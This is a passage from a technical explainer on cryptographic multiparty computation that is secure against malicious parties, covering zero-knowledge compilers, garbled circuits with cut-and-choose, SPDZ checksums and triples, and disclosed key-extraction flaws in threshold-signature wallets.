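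Heath calls this a non-black-box use of cryptography. The compiler's proof has to cover each step inside an encryption function, whereas a program that uses the function as a black box just runs it and takes the output.

*Zero-knowledge from secure multiparty computation* (Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues, 2007) showed how to make the proofs much more efficient. The prover splits its secret information among three imaginary parties and, playing all three itself, runs a protocol in which they jointly check that the statement is true. It then commits to each party's view of the run. The verifier asks the prover to open two of the views, and checks that both parties followed the protocol and that each received the messages the other sent.

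If the statement is false, an honest run would have rejected it, so the prover must have made up at least part of the record. At least one of the three pairs of views then contains a mistake or a contradiction, and the verifier picks such a pair with probability at least one third. After 69 repetitions, the chance that the prover escapes detection is below 2⁻⁴⁰, regardless of the statement's length. A longer statement makes each repetition take longer, but in the colouring proof it also increases the number of repetitions needed.

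The two open views reveal nothing as long as the imagined protocol protects each party against the other two. This protection only needs to hold against semi-honest parties, since the prover runs all of them, so the protocol with XOR shares and oblivious transfer would be enough. Hazay, Venkitasubramaniam and Weiss (2023) write in *Beyond MPC-in-the-Head* that this idea has revolutionised the design of efficient zero-knowledge proofs.

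Even a more efficient proof has to cover the internal steps of the encryption function if the message depends on one. Pass and Wee (2009) avoided this by showing how two parties can build a secure computation of any function from semi-honest oblivious transfer, using the cryptography only as a black box. Such protocols usually rely on cut-and-choose, in which one party prepares many copies of an object and the other opens a random selection to check them.

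The compiler also adds rounds of communication. The original version tosses its coins one at a time, so a protocol that needs a thousand random bits needs at least a thousand rounds to prepare them. This is because of the security proof, which Heath explains for one coin. The simulator receives the coin from the trusted party and has to make the attacker's run produce the same outcome. It commits to a random bit, waits for the attacker's reply, and starts again if the XOR of the two differs from the coin. This takes two attempts on average for one coin, but about 2¹⁰⁰ for a string of 100 coins tossed together.

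Lindell solved this by having the party state its string and prove in zero knowledge that the string matches the commitment, instead of opening the commitment. A real party can't lie about the string because it can't prove a false statement. The simulator can fake the proof, so on its first attempt it can state whatever string produces the right outcome. With this change, compiling a protocol increases its number of rounds by only a constant factor.

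### Wallets with missing or weak proofs

In 2023 security researchers disclosed that many companies had been running protocols of this kind without some of the necessary proofs. Anyone who knows the private key to a cryptocurrency account can spend the money in it, so many wallets split the key between several machines, such as the customer's phone and the wallet company's server. The machines produce a threshold signature for each payment without ever putting the key together, so a thief who takes over one machine should not be able to learn the key.

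*Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets* (Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky, 2024) describes the most extreme case, a protocol that the custodian BitGo had designed for itself. It was essentially a published protocol with every zero-knowledge proof left out, which made it secure only against semi-honest parties. One malicious participant could obtain the whole key during a single signing. The three researchers work for Fireblocks, which sells a competing wallet, but they confirmed the flaw on BitGo's own servers using an account they had opened. BitGo soon withdrew the protocol.

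Fireblocks found the same pattern in a vulnerable wallet library. The programmers had implemented the protocol's message exchange but omitted the parts that provide security, including the proof that would have blocked the attack. The protocol's paper cited a 1998 explanation of the weakness by cryptographers. Tests with honest machines would not have exposed the omission, because honest machines produce valid signatures with or without the proofs.

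Other wallets used two widely adopted protocols, GG18 and GG20, which included proofs but lacked one that each participant had generated its public encryption key correctly. A malicious participant could choose a defective key, take part in 16 signatures that looked normal, and work out the full private key. A 2021 revision meant to close a small leak had made this attack easier. With two parties, the attack on the earlier version needed about a million signatures and caused visible errors. Makriyannis and colleagues recommend adding the missing proof.

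They also attacked programs based on a third protocol, Lindell17, which tells the parties to stop signing for good after any invalid signature. Every implementation they examined kept signing, and an attacker could extract the key over 256 signatures. They don't think following the paper strictly would be the best solution, because someone could then lock a wallet forever by corrupting a single bit. Here too they suggest adding a zero-knowledge proof. In August 2023, Fireblocks announced the flaws in all three protocols under the name *BitForge* and counted more than 15 affected wallet providers, blockchains and open-source projects.

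The security company Verichains (2023) published a separate group of attacks, called TSSHOCK, the same month. In these cases the proofs were present but too weak. One project had reduced the number of repetitions in a proof from 128 to 1 to make it faster. Each repetition halves a cheater's chance of success, so the chance rose from 2⁻¹²⁸ to one half. Even a chance of 2⁻⁴⁰, which is small enough when a cheater gets only one attempt, would have been too large, because these proofs have no live verifier. The prover computes the verifier's random choices by hashing its own messages, so it can try in private until it finds a false proof that works, and send only that one.

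Other projects ran the proof once with a larger random challenge. This is sound in some mathematical settings, but not in the one these protocols use. A third group converted the prover's messages to text before hashing them, and two different lists of numbers could produce the same text. A cheater could then switch between the lists after seeing the challenge. An auditor had reported this ambiguity in one popular library in 2019 and rated it low severity.

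With any of these flaws, one malicious party could typically recover the whole key after one or two signatures without causing an error. Most of the affected libraries had passed at least one security audit. The evidence comes from working demonstrations, some on private test networks, and neither Fireblocks nor Verichains reported that anyone had stolen money this way. But the attacks that cause no errors leave no trace, so a wallet company can't be sure nobody used them before the fix. Verichains therefore advised users of vulnerable wallets to install the corrected software, then generate new keys and move their funds.

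## Garbled circuits and cut-and-choose: checking a random sample

With cut-and-choose, a party inspects a random sample of the other party's work instead of demanding a proof with every message. One of its main uses is to protect garbled circuits, a technique for two-party computation that Andrew Yao introduced in 1986. One party, the maker, encrypts a circuit and sends it to the other, the evaluator, who runs it and learns the result but none of the values inside.

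### An encrypted AND gate

Suppose again that two companies want to know whether both are willing to merge. The function is a single AND gate with three wires, one for each company's bit and one for the result. The first company, the maker, picks two random labels for each wire, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. Real labels are usually 128 bits long, but this example uses four-digit numbers.

| Wire | Label for 0 | Label for 1 |
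|---|---|---|
| First company's bit | 4071 | 9358 |
| Second company's bit | 2816 | 6640 |
| Result | 7593 | 1127 |

The maker then encrypts the gate's truth table. Each entry contains a label for the result, and decrypting it takes one label from each input wire.

| Labels needed to decrypt | Label inside |
|---|---|
| 4071 and 2816 | 7593 |
| 4071 and 6640 | 7593 |
| 9358 and 2816 | 7593 |
| 9358 and 6640 | 1127 |

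The maker shuffles the four encrypted entries and sends them to the second company, along with the label for the maker's own bit. If the maker is willing to merge, that label is 9358, which looks like any other random number to the second company.

The second company also needs the label for its own bit, which it gets by oblivious transfer. The maker offers 2816 and 6640, and a willing second company takes 6640. It can now decrypt exactly one entry, and an extra random bit attached to each label shows it which one. The entry contains 1127, which the maker has told it stands for 1. The second company now knows that both companies are willing, and it reports this to the maker.

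In a larger circuit, each gate's output label serves as a key for the next gate, and the maker reveals which bits the labels represent only for the final wires. The evaluator never has both labels for any wire, so it can decrypt only one entry per gate.

### A circuit for the wrong function

A malicious evaluator can do little harm if the oblivious transfer is secure against malicious parties. Heath (2025) points out in *Authenticated Garbling* that even a semi-honest evaluator might try to decrypt the other entries in private, so the encryption has to prevent this anyway.

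A malicious maker can put 1127 in three of the entries instead of one, which turns the AND gate into an OR gate. The evaluator decrypts only one entry and can't see what the others contain, because the encryption that protects the maker's input also hides those entries.

The maker gains little with a single AND gate, since it could learn the second company's bit just by claiming to be willing. It can gain more with a larger function. If the two companies are comparing bids, the maker could garble a circuit that outputs whether its rival's bid is odd, which it could not learn by entering a false bid.

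The maker could prove in zero knowledge that it garbled the right circuit, as in the GMW compiler, but *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the overhead as prohibitive.

### Why the evaluator must not complain

With cut-and-choose, the maker garbles the same function s times, using new labels each time, and sends all s circuits. The evaluator picks some of them at random, and the maker opens these by revealing the random numbers it used. If any opened circuit is wrong, the evaluator aborts. Otherwise, it evaluates the rest. It can't use the opened circuits for the computation, because it knows all their labels.

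If the evaluator opens half of the circuits, a single bad one escapes inspection half the time. The evaluator may then get different results from different circuits. If so, it knows that the maker has cheated, and the natural response would be to abort.

An evaluator that aborts whenever the circuits' results conflict can leak its input, as Lindell (2015) explains in *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries*. The maker can design a bad circuit to output garbage if the first bit of the evaluator's input is 0 and the correct result if it is 1. The evaluator then aborts if the bit is 0 and continues if it is 1, so the maker learns the bit. A protocol that permits this selective-failure attack does not provide security with abort.

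Earlier protocols therefore had the evaluator accept the majority result and keep quiet about any conflict. Lindell calls this absurd, since the evaluator knows the maker is cheating but can do nothing about it.

The maker can carry out the same attack through the oblivious transfers, even if every circuit is correct. It offers the right label for 1 and a useless number for 0. An evaluator whose bit is 0 can't run any of the circuits and has to stop, which reveals the bit. To prevent this, the evaluator can split each bit into, say, 41 random bits whose XOR is the original, and the circuit can recombine them. Any 40 of these bits are completely random, so if the maker spoils a label in 40 or fewer of the transfers, the chance that the evaluator stops doesn't depend on the original bit. If the maker spoils a label in all 41, the evaluator stops with probability at least 1 − 2⁻⁴⁰, whatever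 the original bit was. Other encodings need fewer transfers.

Both parties must also use the same input in every circuit. An evaluator that could enter a different bid in each circuit would learn how its rival's bid compares with each of them. To prevent this, the parties run one oblivious transfer for each bit of the evaluator's input, which delivers that bit's labels for all the circuits together. The maker must prove that the labels it sends for its own input represent the same bits in every circuit.

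### From 128 circuits to 40

Under the majority rule, a cheating maker needs enough bad circuits to win the vote, and the evaluator must not open any of them. Suppose the maker sends 128 circuits and the evaluator opens 64. The maker needs about 32 bad circuits among the remaining 64. The first bad circuit stays unopened with probability 64/128, the next with probability 63/127, and so on down to 33/97. The probability that all 32 stay unopened is the product of these, about 2⁻⁴⁰.

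If the evaluator opens half of s circuits, the maker succeeds with probability at most 2^(−0.311s). Opening 60%, the best percentage for the majority rule, lowers this to 2^(−0.32s), so 125 circuits are enough for an error of 2⁻⁴⁰. Opening more circuits makes the evaluator more likely to find a bad one but leaves fewer good ones to outvote the bad. Using three fewer circuits doesn't necessarily make the protocol faster, because checking a circuit takes about four times as many encryptions as evaluating one.

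Lindell's protocol, which he first presented in 2013, needs only 40 circuits because it does away with the vote:

1. The maker garbles s circuits, using the same two labels for each output wire in all of them. The evaluator tosses a coin for each circuit to decide whether to open it or evaluate it.
2. The evaluator runs the circuits it chose to evaluate. If two of them give different results, it now has both labels for some output wire. Correct circuits would never give it both, so the pair of labels proves that the maker cheated.
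3. The parties run a second, smaller secure computation. The maker enters the same input as before. The evaluator enters its proof of cheating, or random numbers if it has none. If the proof is valid, the evaluator receives the maker's input. Otherwise it receives nothing.
4. The maker opens the circuits that the evaluator chose to check. It can't do this any earlier, because an opened circuit reveals both labels for every output wire, and the evaluator could use them to forge a proof.

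An evaluator that has the maker's input can compute the correct result by itself. The maker receives nothing from the second computation, so it can't tell whether the evaluator caught it cheating, and the evaluator's behaviour reveals nothing about the evaluator's own input.

The maker can now cheat only if every opened circuit is good and every evaluated circuit is bad. For any mixture of good and bad circuits it sends, only one of the 2ˢ possible sequences of coin tosses produces that split, so the error is 2⁻ˢ. If the evaluator instead always opened exactly 20 of 40 circuits, there would be only about 2³⁷ possible selections, and the error would be about eight times as large as with 40 independent coin tosses.

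| Method | Circuits sent | Opened | Evaluated | Bad circuits a cheater needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, half opened | 128 | 64 | 64 | about half of those evaluated |
| Majority, 60% opened | 125 | 75 | 50 | about half of those evaluated |
| Lindell's protocol | 40 | about 20 | about 20 | all of those evaluated |

The second computation uses the majority rule and needs about three times as many circuits as the first, but they are small because their size depends only on the length of the maker's input. Lindell estimated the effect for AES, a standard cipher that researchers often use as a test, with one party supplying the key and the other the message. The AES circuit has 6,800 AND gates, so 40 copies have 272,000. The second computation adds about 16,000, for a total of about 288,000, compared with 850,000 for 125 copies under the majority rule. Total traffic falls by about 60%.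 With 128-bit inputs, as in AES, the method stops reducing the number of gates when the circuit has fewer than about 200 AND gates, because the second computation then adds more gates than the 85 fewer copies remove.

Huang, Katz and Evans, in *Efficient Secure Two-Party Computation Using Symmetric Cut-and-Choose*, independently achieved nearly the same error probability by having both parties garble circuits. A party accepts a result only if at least one of its own circuits and at least one of the other party's produce it. Since an honest party's circuits are all correct, a cheater again succeeds only if all of its unchecked circuits are bad. The parties send twice as many circuits in total as in Lindell's protocol, but they can work at the same time.

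### Sharing the checks among many runs

In a single run, s circuits seem to be the fewest that can give an error of 2⁻ˢ. *Cut-and-Choose Yao-Based Secure Computation in the Online/Offline and Batch Settings*, by Lindell and Riva, shows that two parties who compute the same function many times can use fewer circuits per run. The maker garbles the circuits for all the runs together. The evaluator opens some of them and distributes the rest at random into buckets, one for each run. With a version of Lindell's second computation, a run is secure if its bucket contains at least one good circuit.

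For 1,024 runs and an error of 2⁻⁴⁰, the maker prepares 7,229 circuits. The evaluator opens about 15% of them and puts six in each bucket, so each run uses about seven circuits on average instead of 40. If the maker spoils only six circuits, all six have a reasonable chance of escaping inspection, but the probability that they end up in the same bucket is about 2⁻⁵⁶. If it spoils several hundred, the evaluator will almost certainly open one. The average drops to 20 circuits per run with only ten runs, and to 4.08 with about a million.

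The parties can prepare and check the circuits before they have their inputs, and extra checking at that stage saves work later. With 1,024 runs, for example, buckets of four are enough if the maker prepares 40 circuits per run and the evaluator opens 90% of them.

Nielsen and Orlandi had already applied sampling to individual gates in 2009. The evaluator checks some of the gates, and the parties join the rest into a circuit with enough spare gates to tolerate a few bad ones. In 2017, the fastest program that sampled gates was still slower for a single run than the fastest one that sampled whole circuits.

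### One authenticated circuit

Wang, Ranellucci and Katz (2017), in *Authenticated Garbling and Efficient Maliciously Secure Two-Party Computation*, avoided sampling whole circuits by having the two parties garble a single circuit together. Each wire has a random mask bit, which the parties hold as XOR shares so that neither knows it. The evaluator sees only each wire's masked value, which is the XOR of its true value and the mask. The parties also hold shares of every entry in the encrypted tables. The maker's share of the masked bit in each entry carries a tag that the evaluator can check and the maker can't forge, much like the tags in Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol.

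The maker can still spoil an entry. If the evaluator needs that entry, it finds that the tag doesn't match and aborts, and the maker learns the masked values. Suppose the maker spoils the entry for masked values 0 and 0 in one AND gate. Because the masks are random, the evaluator needs this entry with probability 1/4 whatever the true values are. The maker doesn't know the masks, so it learns nothing about the true values from the abort. The evaluator can therefore complain openly, which it couldn't safely do when ordinary garbled circuits gave conflicting results.

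Wang and colleagues compared running times for AES and SHA-256, a standard hash function, on two machines on a local network, with an error of 2⁻⁴⁰.

| Protocol | AES (milliseconds) | SHA-256 (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest garbled circuit | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| Cut-and-choose, single run | 42 | 434 |
| Authenticated garbling, single run | 16.6 | 157 |
| Cut-and-choose, average over 1,024 runs | 6.4 | 56.4 |
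| Authenticated garbling, average over 1,024 runs | 6.7 | 84.8 |

The single-run times leave out a start-up step of about 20 milliseconds. For one run, authenticated garbling was more than twice as fast as cut-and-choose, but eight to 16 times slower than the semi-honest protocol. In large batches, cut-and-choose was slightly faster for AES and clearly faster for SHA-256. However, cut-and-choose requires the parties to know the function before they start preparing, whereas authenticated garbling lets them do most of the preparation before they choose one. For a single AES run with authenticated garbling, this early preparation takes 10.9 of the 16.6 milliseconds, and the last stage, after the parties have their inputs, takes less than one millisecond.

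All the protocols in the table use a fixed number of rounds, however many layers of gates the circuit has. The GMW protocol with XOR shares needs another round of messages for each layer of AND gates. AES has about 50 such layers, and a round takes at least half a millisecond even on a local network. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate that any protocol of that type would need at least 25 milliseconds.

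*Authenticated Garbling with Tensor Gates* (Khambhati, Vural and colleagues, 2025) describes authenticated garbling as the leading approach to two-party computation that is secure against malicious adversaries and takes a fixed number of rounds. The paper's version reduces the data the parties must exchange for operations such as matrix multiplication.

### The traffic per gate

The usual semi-honest baseline is the half-gates method from *Two Halves Make a Whole* (Zahur, Rosulek and Evans, 2015). The garbler sends 2κ bits for each AND gate and nothing for XOR gates, where κ is the length of a label in bits. With 128-bit labels, that is 256 bits per AND gate.

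In a paper whose journal version appeared in 2025, Cui and colleagues reduced the traffic for malicious security to 2κ + 5 bits in each direction, or 261 bits when κ is 128. They run two executions and compare them on every wire. This reveals any cheating without a separate tag on each entry, but both parties must send a lot of data. A second version sends slightly more in the busier direction and much less overall.

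| Protocol | Bits per AND gate, busier direction | Bits per AND gate, both directions | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gates, semi-honest | 256 | 256 | 3 |
| Cui and colleagues, first version | 261 | 522 | 11 |
| Cui and colleagues, second version | 299 | 300 | 10 |

The figure of 2κ + 5 therefore omits half the traffic. This matters little on a cable that can carry data both ways at full speed, but the second version is better on most wireless links, which can't. The count also leaves out computing time and the basic oblivious transfers that both versions start from, although these add less than half a bit each. The extra rounds can cause a noticeable delay if the parties are far apart and the circuit is small.

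Half-gates also no longer gives the smallest semi-honest circuit. Rosulek and Roy's *Three Halves Make a Whole* reduced an AND gate to 1.5κ + 5 bits, or 197. Cui and colleagues' 261 bits are about a third more, but they knew of no way to authenticate the smaller circuit.

*BitGC*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, cuts the data sent much further, to one bit per gate for semi-honest security. The maker sends a short encrypted seed, and the evaluator expands it into most of the garbled circuit without decrypting it, which takes more computing. The same team's *Authenticated BitGC for Actively Secure Rate-One 2PC* (2025) adds malicious security and needs at most two bits per gate. Both methods rely on newer mathematical assumptions than the half-gates method.

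### What random sampling requires

Cut-and-choose suits garbled circuits because the maker can produce as many as the evaluator wants, and any of them can perform the computation. Opening some of them takes time and bandwidth but reveals no secrets, because the maker garbles them before anyone enters an input. The maker's input can't be sampled, because there is only one and opening it would reveal it. The maker therefore has to prove separately that it uses the same input in every circuit, and even that proof doesn't show that the input is true.

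The maker must also send the circuits before it can predict which ones the evaluator will open. If it knew the coin tosses in Lindell's protocol, it could cheat successfully every time by spoiling only the circuits the evaluator was going to run. The evaluator must also be unable to change its selection, because if it could open a circuit and then receive the maker's input labels for it, it could read the maker's input. Lindell therefore has the evaluator choose during the oblivious transfers, before the circuits arrive. For each circuit it chooses not to open, it receives a secret number, which it later shows to the maker as proof of that choice.

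Checking an opened circuit requires no judgement, because the parties have agreed on the function and garbling is a fixed calculation once the maker has revealed its random numbers. The evaluator can repeat the calculation and compare the results bit by bit. The error of 2⁻⁴⁰ depends on this exact check. If the evaluator had to judge whether a circuit looked right, and one kind of bad circuit always did, the maker could send only circuits of that kind, and opening more circuits would not reduce the error.

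The evaluator must also respond to problems without revealing its input. If it opens a bad circuit, it can abort openly, because it chose which circuits to open at random, independently of its input. But a conflict between evaluated circuits may arise only for certain inputs, so the evaluator must behave the same way whether or not it finds one.

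## Checksums on secret shares, and what malicious security costs in practice

Statistics and machine learning consist mainly of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, which parties can usually do more efficiently on secret shares than in a garbled circuit. BGW also computes on shares, but it needs an honest majority. In 2012, *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*, by Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, presented a protocol that computes on shares even if all parties but one are malicious. Cryptographers call it SPDZ, after its inventors' initials, and have since developed a family of protocols from it.

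### A tag for every shared value

In SPDZ, the parties split each number into shares that add up to it modulo a prime p. As with the XOR shares in the GMW protocol, a party can change a shared value by changing its own share, and the others can't detect the change.

SPDZ therefore gives each shared value a checksum, called a tag. The parties hold shares of a random key α, which none of them knows. For every shared value x, they also hold shares of its tag, αx. The table shows an example with p = 101, α = 37 and x = 5.

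| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the key α | 20 | 60 | 58 | 37 |
| Shares of x | 30 | 90 | 87 | 5 |
| Shares of the tag αx | 11 | 50 | 23 | 84 |

Suppose party 3 wants the others to read 6 instead of 5. It reports 88 instead of 87, but it must also raise its share of the tag by α, which is 37. Its own share of the key doesn't reveal α. Even if party 2 joins in, their two shares add up to 17, but party 1's share could be anything. All 101 values of α are equally likely to them, so they succeed with probability 1/101.

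To avoid detection, a cheater who changes x by some amount must change the tag by α times that amount. Because p is prime, each pair of changes fits exactly one value of α, so the cheater must guess α and succeeds with probability 1/p. With a 64-bit prime, this is about one in 18 quintillion, however powerful the cheater's computer.

Processors are faster at arithmetic modulo a power of two, such as 2⁶⁴, but the tags are much weaker with such a modulus. If a cheater adds 2⁶³ to x, the tag must change by α × 2⁶³, which is 0 if α is even and 2⁶³ if α is odd, so the cheater has a one in two chance of guessing right. De Viti and colleagues describe how SPDZ2k, a later member of the family, solves this by making the numbers s bits longer, which reduces the cheater's chance to at most 2⁻ˢ.

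Earlier protocols of this type tagged the shares instead of the value, and every party had its own key. With n parties, each value needed about n² tags, or about 100 for ten parties. In SPDZ, each party stores one share of one tag for each value, however many parties take part.

### Checking tags while the key is secret

The parties need α to check a tag, but anyone who knows α can forge tags. SPDZ therefore postpones the checks. During the computation, the parties open various masked values by adding up their shares, and they continue without knowing whether the totals are correct. They check everything just before they open the result:

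1. They open a random number e and compute a weighted sum of all the values opened so far, with weights e, e², e³ and so on.
2. Each party computes the same weighted sum of its tag shares and commits to it. It also commits to its shares of the result and of the result's tag.
3. They open α.
4. They open the tag sums and check that these add up to α times the weighted sum of the values. If not, they abort.
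5. They open the shares of the result and check its tag.

By the time a cheater learns α, it can no longer change its tag shares. The weighted sum also combines what may be millions of checks into one. Several errors could cancel out in the sum, but with a million opened values this happens for at most a million values of e, which is a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁴ with a 64-bit prime.

SPDZ provides only security with abort, because a cheater can wait for the others' shares in the last step and then refuse to open its own. The honest parties don't find out who cheated. Damgård and colleagues knew that a protocol could identify cheaters, but not how to do it without making the work grow faster with the number of parties. De Viti and colleagues point out that an attacker can block a computation by forcing repeated aborts. Protocols with "identifiable abort" expose at least one cheater each time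 the computation aborts.

### Multiplying with prepared triples

Adding shared values takes no messages here either, and the tags remain valid because αx + αy = α(x + y). For multiplication, the parties use a method that Donald Beaver published in the early 1990s. In advance, they prepare a triple of shared numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random, c = ab, and nobody knows any of the three.

To multiply x by y, the parties open the differences u = x − a and v = y − b. These reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random. Since x = a + u and y = b + v,

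xy = (a + u)(b + v) = c + ub + va + uv.

The parties all know u and v, so they can compute their shares of the right-hand side without further messages. Suppose x is 5, y is 7 and the triple is 40, 90 and 65 (the remainder of 3,600 modulo 101). Then u is 66 and v is 18. The formula gives 65 + 66 × 90 + 18 × 40 + 66 × 18 = 7,913, which leaves the remainder 35 modulo 101, equal to 5 × 7.

Each triple can be used only once. If the parties masked two secrets with the same a, the opened values would reveal the difference between the secrets.

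### Sacrificing triples to catch bad ones

A cheater might corrupt the preparation so that c is 66 instead of 65. The multiplication would then give 36, a wrong product with a valid tag. Tags show that nobody has altered a number since it was tagged, but they can't show that c equaled ab.

The parties therefore test each triple against a second one, f, g and h, where h should equal fg. They open a random number t, then the masked values r = ta − f and s = b − g. Finally, they compute

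tc − h − sf − rg − sr

and open the result. If both triples are correct, all the terms cancel and the result is 0. If c is too large by 1 and h is too large by 20, the result is t − 20, so the cheater escapes only if t happens to be 20. Since the errors were already in place before anyone knew t, this has probability 1/p. The parties then throw the second triple away and use the first.

With cut-and-choose, the parties never inspect the circuits they use. Sacrifice tests every triple they keep, but each test uses up another triple. It also needs a large range for t. If the parties computed on single bits, t could only be 0 or 1, and a cheater would go undetected half the time. According to De Viti and colleagues, this is why relatives of SPDZ that work on bits, such as Tinier, use cut-and-choose.

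### A slow preparation phase and a fast online phase

The triples don't depend on the inputs or the function, so the parties can prepare them well in advance. SPDZ prepares them with somewhat homomorphic encryption, which allows a limited number of calculations on encrypted numbers. The parties encrypt their random shares of a and b, combine and multiply the ciphertexts, and jointly decrypt the product in a way that gives each party a share of c. They also prove in zero knowledge that they know what their ciphertexts contain.

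The joint decryption is secure only against semi-honest parties. This is enough because the worst a malicious party can do at that point is add an error, which the later checks will catch.

Once the triples are ready, the online phase needs no encryption and is secure even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Preparing the triples still relies on computational assumptions, which is consistent with the proof that two parties need them.

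Damgård and colleagues timed both phases with three parties on a local network, using a 64-bit prime. Preparing one multiplication took about 13 milliseconds on average, and carrying it out online took 0.05 milliseconds. At those speeds, a computation with a million multiplications needs about three and a half hours of preparation and 50 seconds online. A comparison that counts only the online phase can make malicious security look much faster than it is.

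### Comparing protocols on the same tasks

De Viti and colleagues measured whole runs, including preparation, in one software framework, MP-SPDZ. They gave each party one processor core on a fast local network. Most tests had three parties. The table shows which maliciously secure protocols were fastest.

| Task | Honest majority | All but one may be malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two lists of 1,024 numbers | PS-Rep-Ring, SY-Rep-Ring | Tinier |
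| Sort 1,024 numbers | SY-Rep-Ring, SY-Rep-Field | Tinier |
| Inner product of two lists of 65,536 numbers | SY-Rep-Ring | SPDZ2k, Mascot |
| Multiply two 128 × 128 matrices | SY-Rep-Ring | LowGear |

In the right-hand column, which protocol does best depends on the type of arithmetic. Comparing and sorting depend on the individual bits of a number, which suits Tinier. An inner product is a sum of products, so protocols that work on whole numbers do better. Multiplying the matrices takes about two million multiplications, which favors LowGear because it is especially good at making triples. In the middle column, PS-Rep-Ring falls behind as the number of multiplications grows, because it checks its triples after the computation instead of before.

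A maliciously secure protocol was sometimes faster than a semi-honest one. On a slow network, PS-Rep-Ring compared the lists faster than Yao's semi-honest garbled circuits, which send far more data because their labels are long. But PS-Rep-Ring needs three independent parties, at least two of them honest, so a designer who can find only two would need a two-party protocol such as garbled circuits.

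### Why one overhead is 200% and another 4%

Measuring the overhead of malicious security alone requires keeping the task and the type of protocol the same. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a two-party task. One party has a private neural network, the other has a private image, and they want to prove that small changes to the image can't change how the network classifies it. The test network had five layers of 256 neurons and recognised handwritten digits. The semi-honest protocol was Semi2k, which is SPDZ2k without its protections against malicious parties.

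| Protocol | Adversary | Online time | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi2k | Semi-honest | 183 seconds | 1.26 terabytes |
| SPDZ2k | Malicious | 586 seconds | 10.88 terabytes |
| Song and colleagues' own | Semi-honest | 4.3 seconds | 113 megabytes |

SPDZ2k took about 3.2 times as long as Semi2k and, by Song and colleagues' calculation, sent 8.7 times as much data. Their own protocol, designed for this task, was over 40 times faster than Semi2k, so the choice of protocol made a much bigger difference than the choice between semi-honest and malicious security. The last row leaves out 14 seconds of preparation and 5.7 gigabytes of prepared data, which a trusted dealer supplies. Song and colleagues have not built a maliciously secure version of their protocol, but they expect one could be much more efficient than SPDZ2k.

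*Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026) reports a far smaller overhead for decision trees, which classify a case through a series of comparisons, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above a threshold. A hospital stores an encrypted tree on two servers, and a patient sends them encrypted data. The servers never communicate with each other, and each sends the patient a share of the answer.

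To protect against a malicious server, the patient chooses a secret key A and sends it to the servers in encrypted form. For each possible answer, the servers return shares of the answer and of A times the answer, and the patient checks that the two match. For a small tree that predicts heart disease, this increased the servers' time from 2.25 to 2.33 seconds and the patient's traffic from 210 to 213 kilobytes. The servers' time increased by 3–4% for every tree tested, and the extra traffic was negligible for larger trees.

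The overhead is small mainly because only the answers have tags. In SPDZ2k, every shared value has one, the numbers are longer, and the parties use extra triples for the checks. In Li and Zhang's protocol, each comparison of two ten-bit numbers takes 38 multiplications on encrypted data, and the check adds only one multiplication for each possible answer. When Li and Zhang tried a general method that also tags the intermediate values, the servers took about twice as long.

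Their protocol also assumes a weaker threat model, in which only the servers may be malicious and they do not collude. The patient is trusted to hold the key, so the parties do not have to compute with a key that none of them knows.

The percentage overhead of malicious security also depends on how slow the semi-honest version is. With almost no network delay, an older semi-honest protocol evaluated the heart-disease tree in 0.026 seconds, about 90 times faster than Li and Zhang's protocol. Li and Zhang's protocol is faster when network delay is high, because its servers don't need to exchange messages. With a round trip of 160 milliseconds, it took 2.33 seconds, while the best older protocol took 3.44 seconds.

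Leaving the comparisons untagged also seems to leave a gap. For each possible answer, the servers compute a number that is 0 only if that answer is right, and they multiply it by a random factor to hide everything else from the patient. Li and Zhang argue that a malicious server has almost no chance of moving the 0 to another answer. But both servers know the random factors, so a server can adjust its shares to move the 0 if it correctly guesses the outcome of the first comparison, which it has at least an even chance of doing. The patient would then receive a scrambled answer that passes the check, and would have to notice that it isn't one of the possible diagnoses.

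### Which model real systems use

The Danish sugar-beet auction in 2008 used a semi-honest protocol, which kept the bids secret as long as no two of the three operators pooled their shares. An Estonian study in 2015 also used a semi-honest protocol. It linked ten million tax records with half a million education records to find out whether students who work are less likely to graduate on time. Three organisations held shares of the records, and none could read them alone.

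A few established organisations ran each system, which suits the semi-honest model. In the auction, Danisco and the farmers' association were on opposite sides of the market, so they had little reason to pool their shares. But Danisco had a financial interest in the price, and a semi-honest protocol does not prevent a server from changing the result, so the farmers had to rely on the operators to run the agreed software. Cryptocurrency wallets can't rely on every party to do so, as the attacks on BitGo's protocol and others showed.

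*SecDVA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixed adversary model in a research prototype that helps a buyer decide whether a dataset is worth its price. The system estimates how much the seller's data would improve the buyer's private AI model. The protocol treats both parties as potentially malicious because the seller could gain by inflating the estimate, and the buyer could try to reconstruct the data without paying.

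Wang and colleagues assume a semi-honest third party, the dealer, that supplies the triples and other random material. This avoids the slow joint preparation, and the dealer learns nothing about the inputs unless it colludes with the buyer or the seller. The system can assess a batch of data for a large model in about two hours. It also makes the seller commit to the dataset, so the seller can't have one dataset valued and then deliver another.

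## Cheating deterred by a chance of being caught

Cheating almost never succeeds against a protocol with full malicious security, but in 2007 such protocols were still very inefficient. One of the best two-party protocols of the time needed at least 680 garbled circuits for a reasonable error probability, although its designers conjectured that 160 would be enough. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010), first presented at a conference in 2007, proposed a model between the semi-honest and malicious ones.

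They argued that many companies would cheat if they could get away with it, so the semi-honest model doesn't describe them. But the embarrassment and bad press of being caught would deter these companies. The same goes for country-club members who want to rig the election of their president, and for online players who would lose their place in the game if caught. Parties like these are called covert adversaries.

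A protocol for this model has a deterrence factor ε, the smallest probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. It can be as low as 1/2, whereas the protocols in the last two sections let a cheater succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Cheating means achieving something impossible in the ideal model, such as learning another party's bid.

### What counts as catching a cheater

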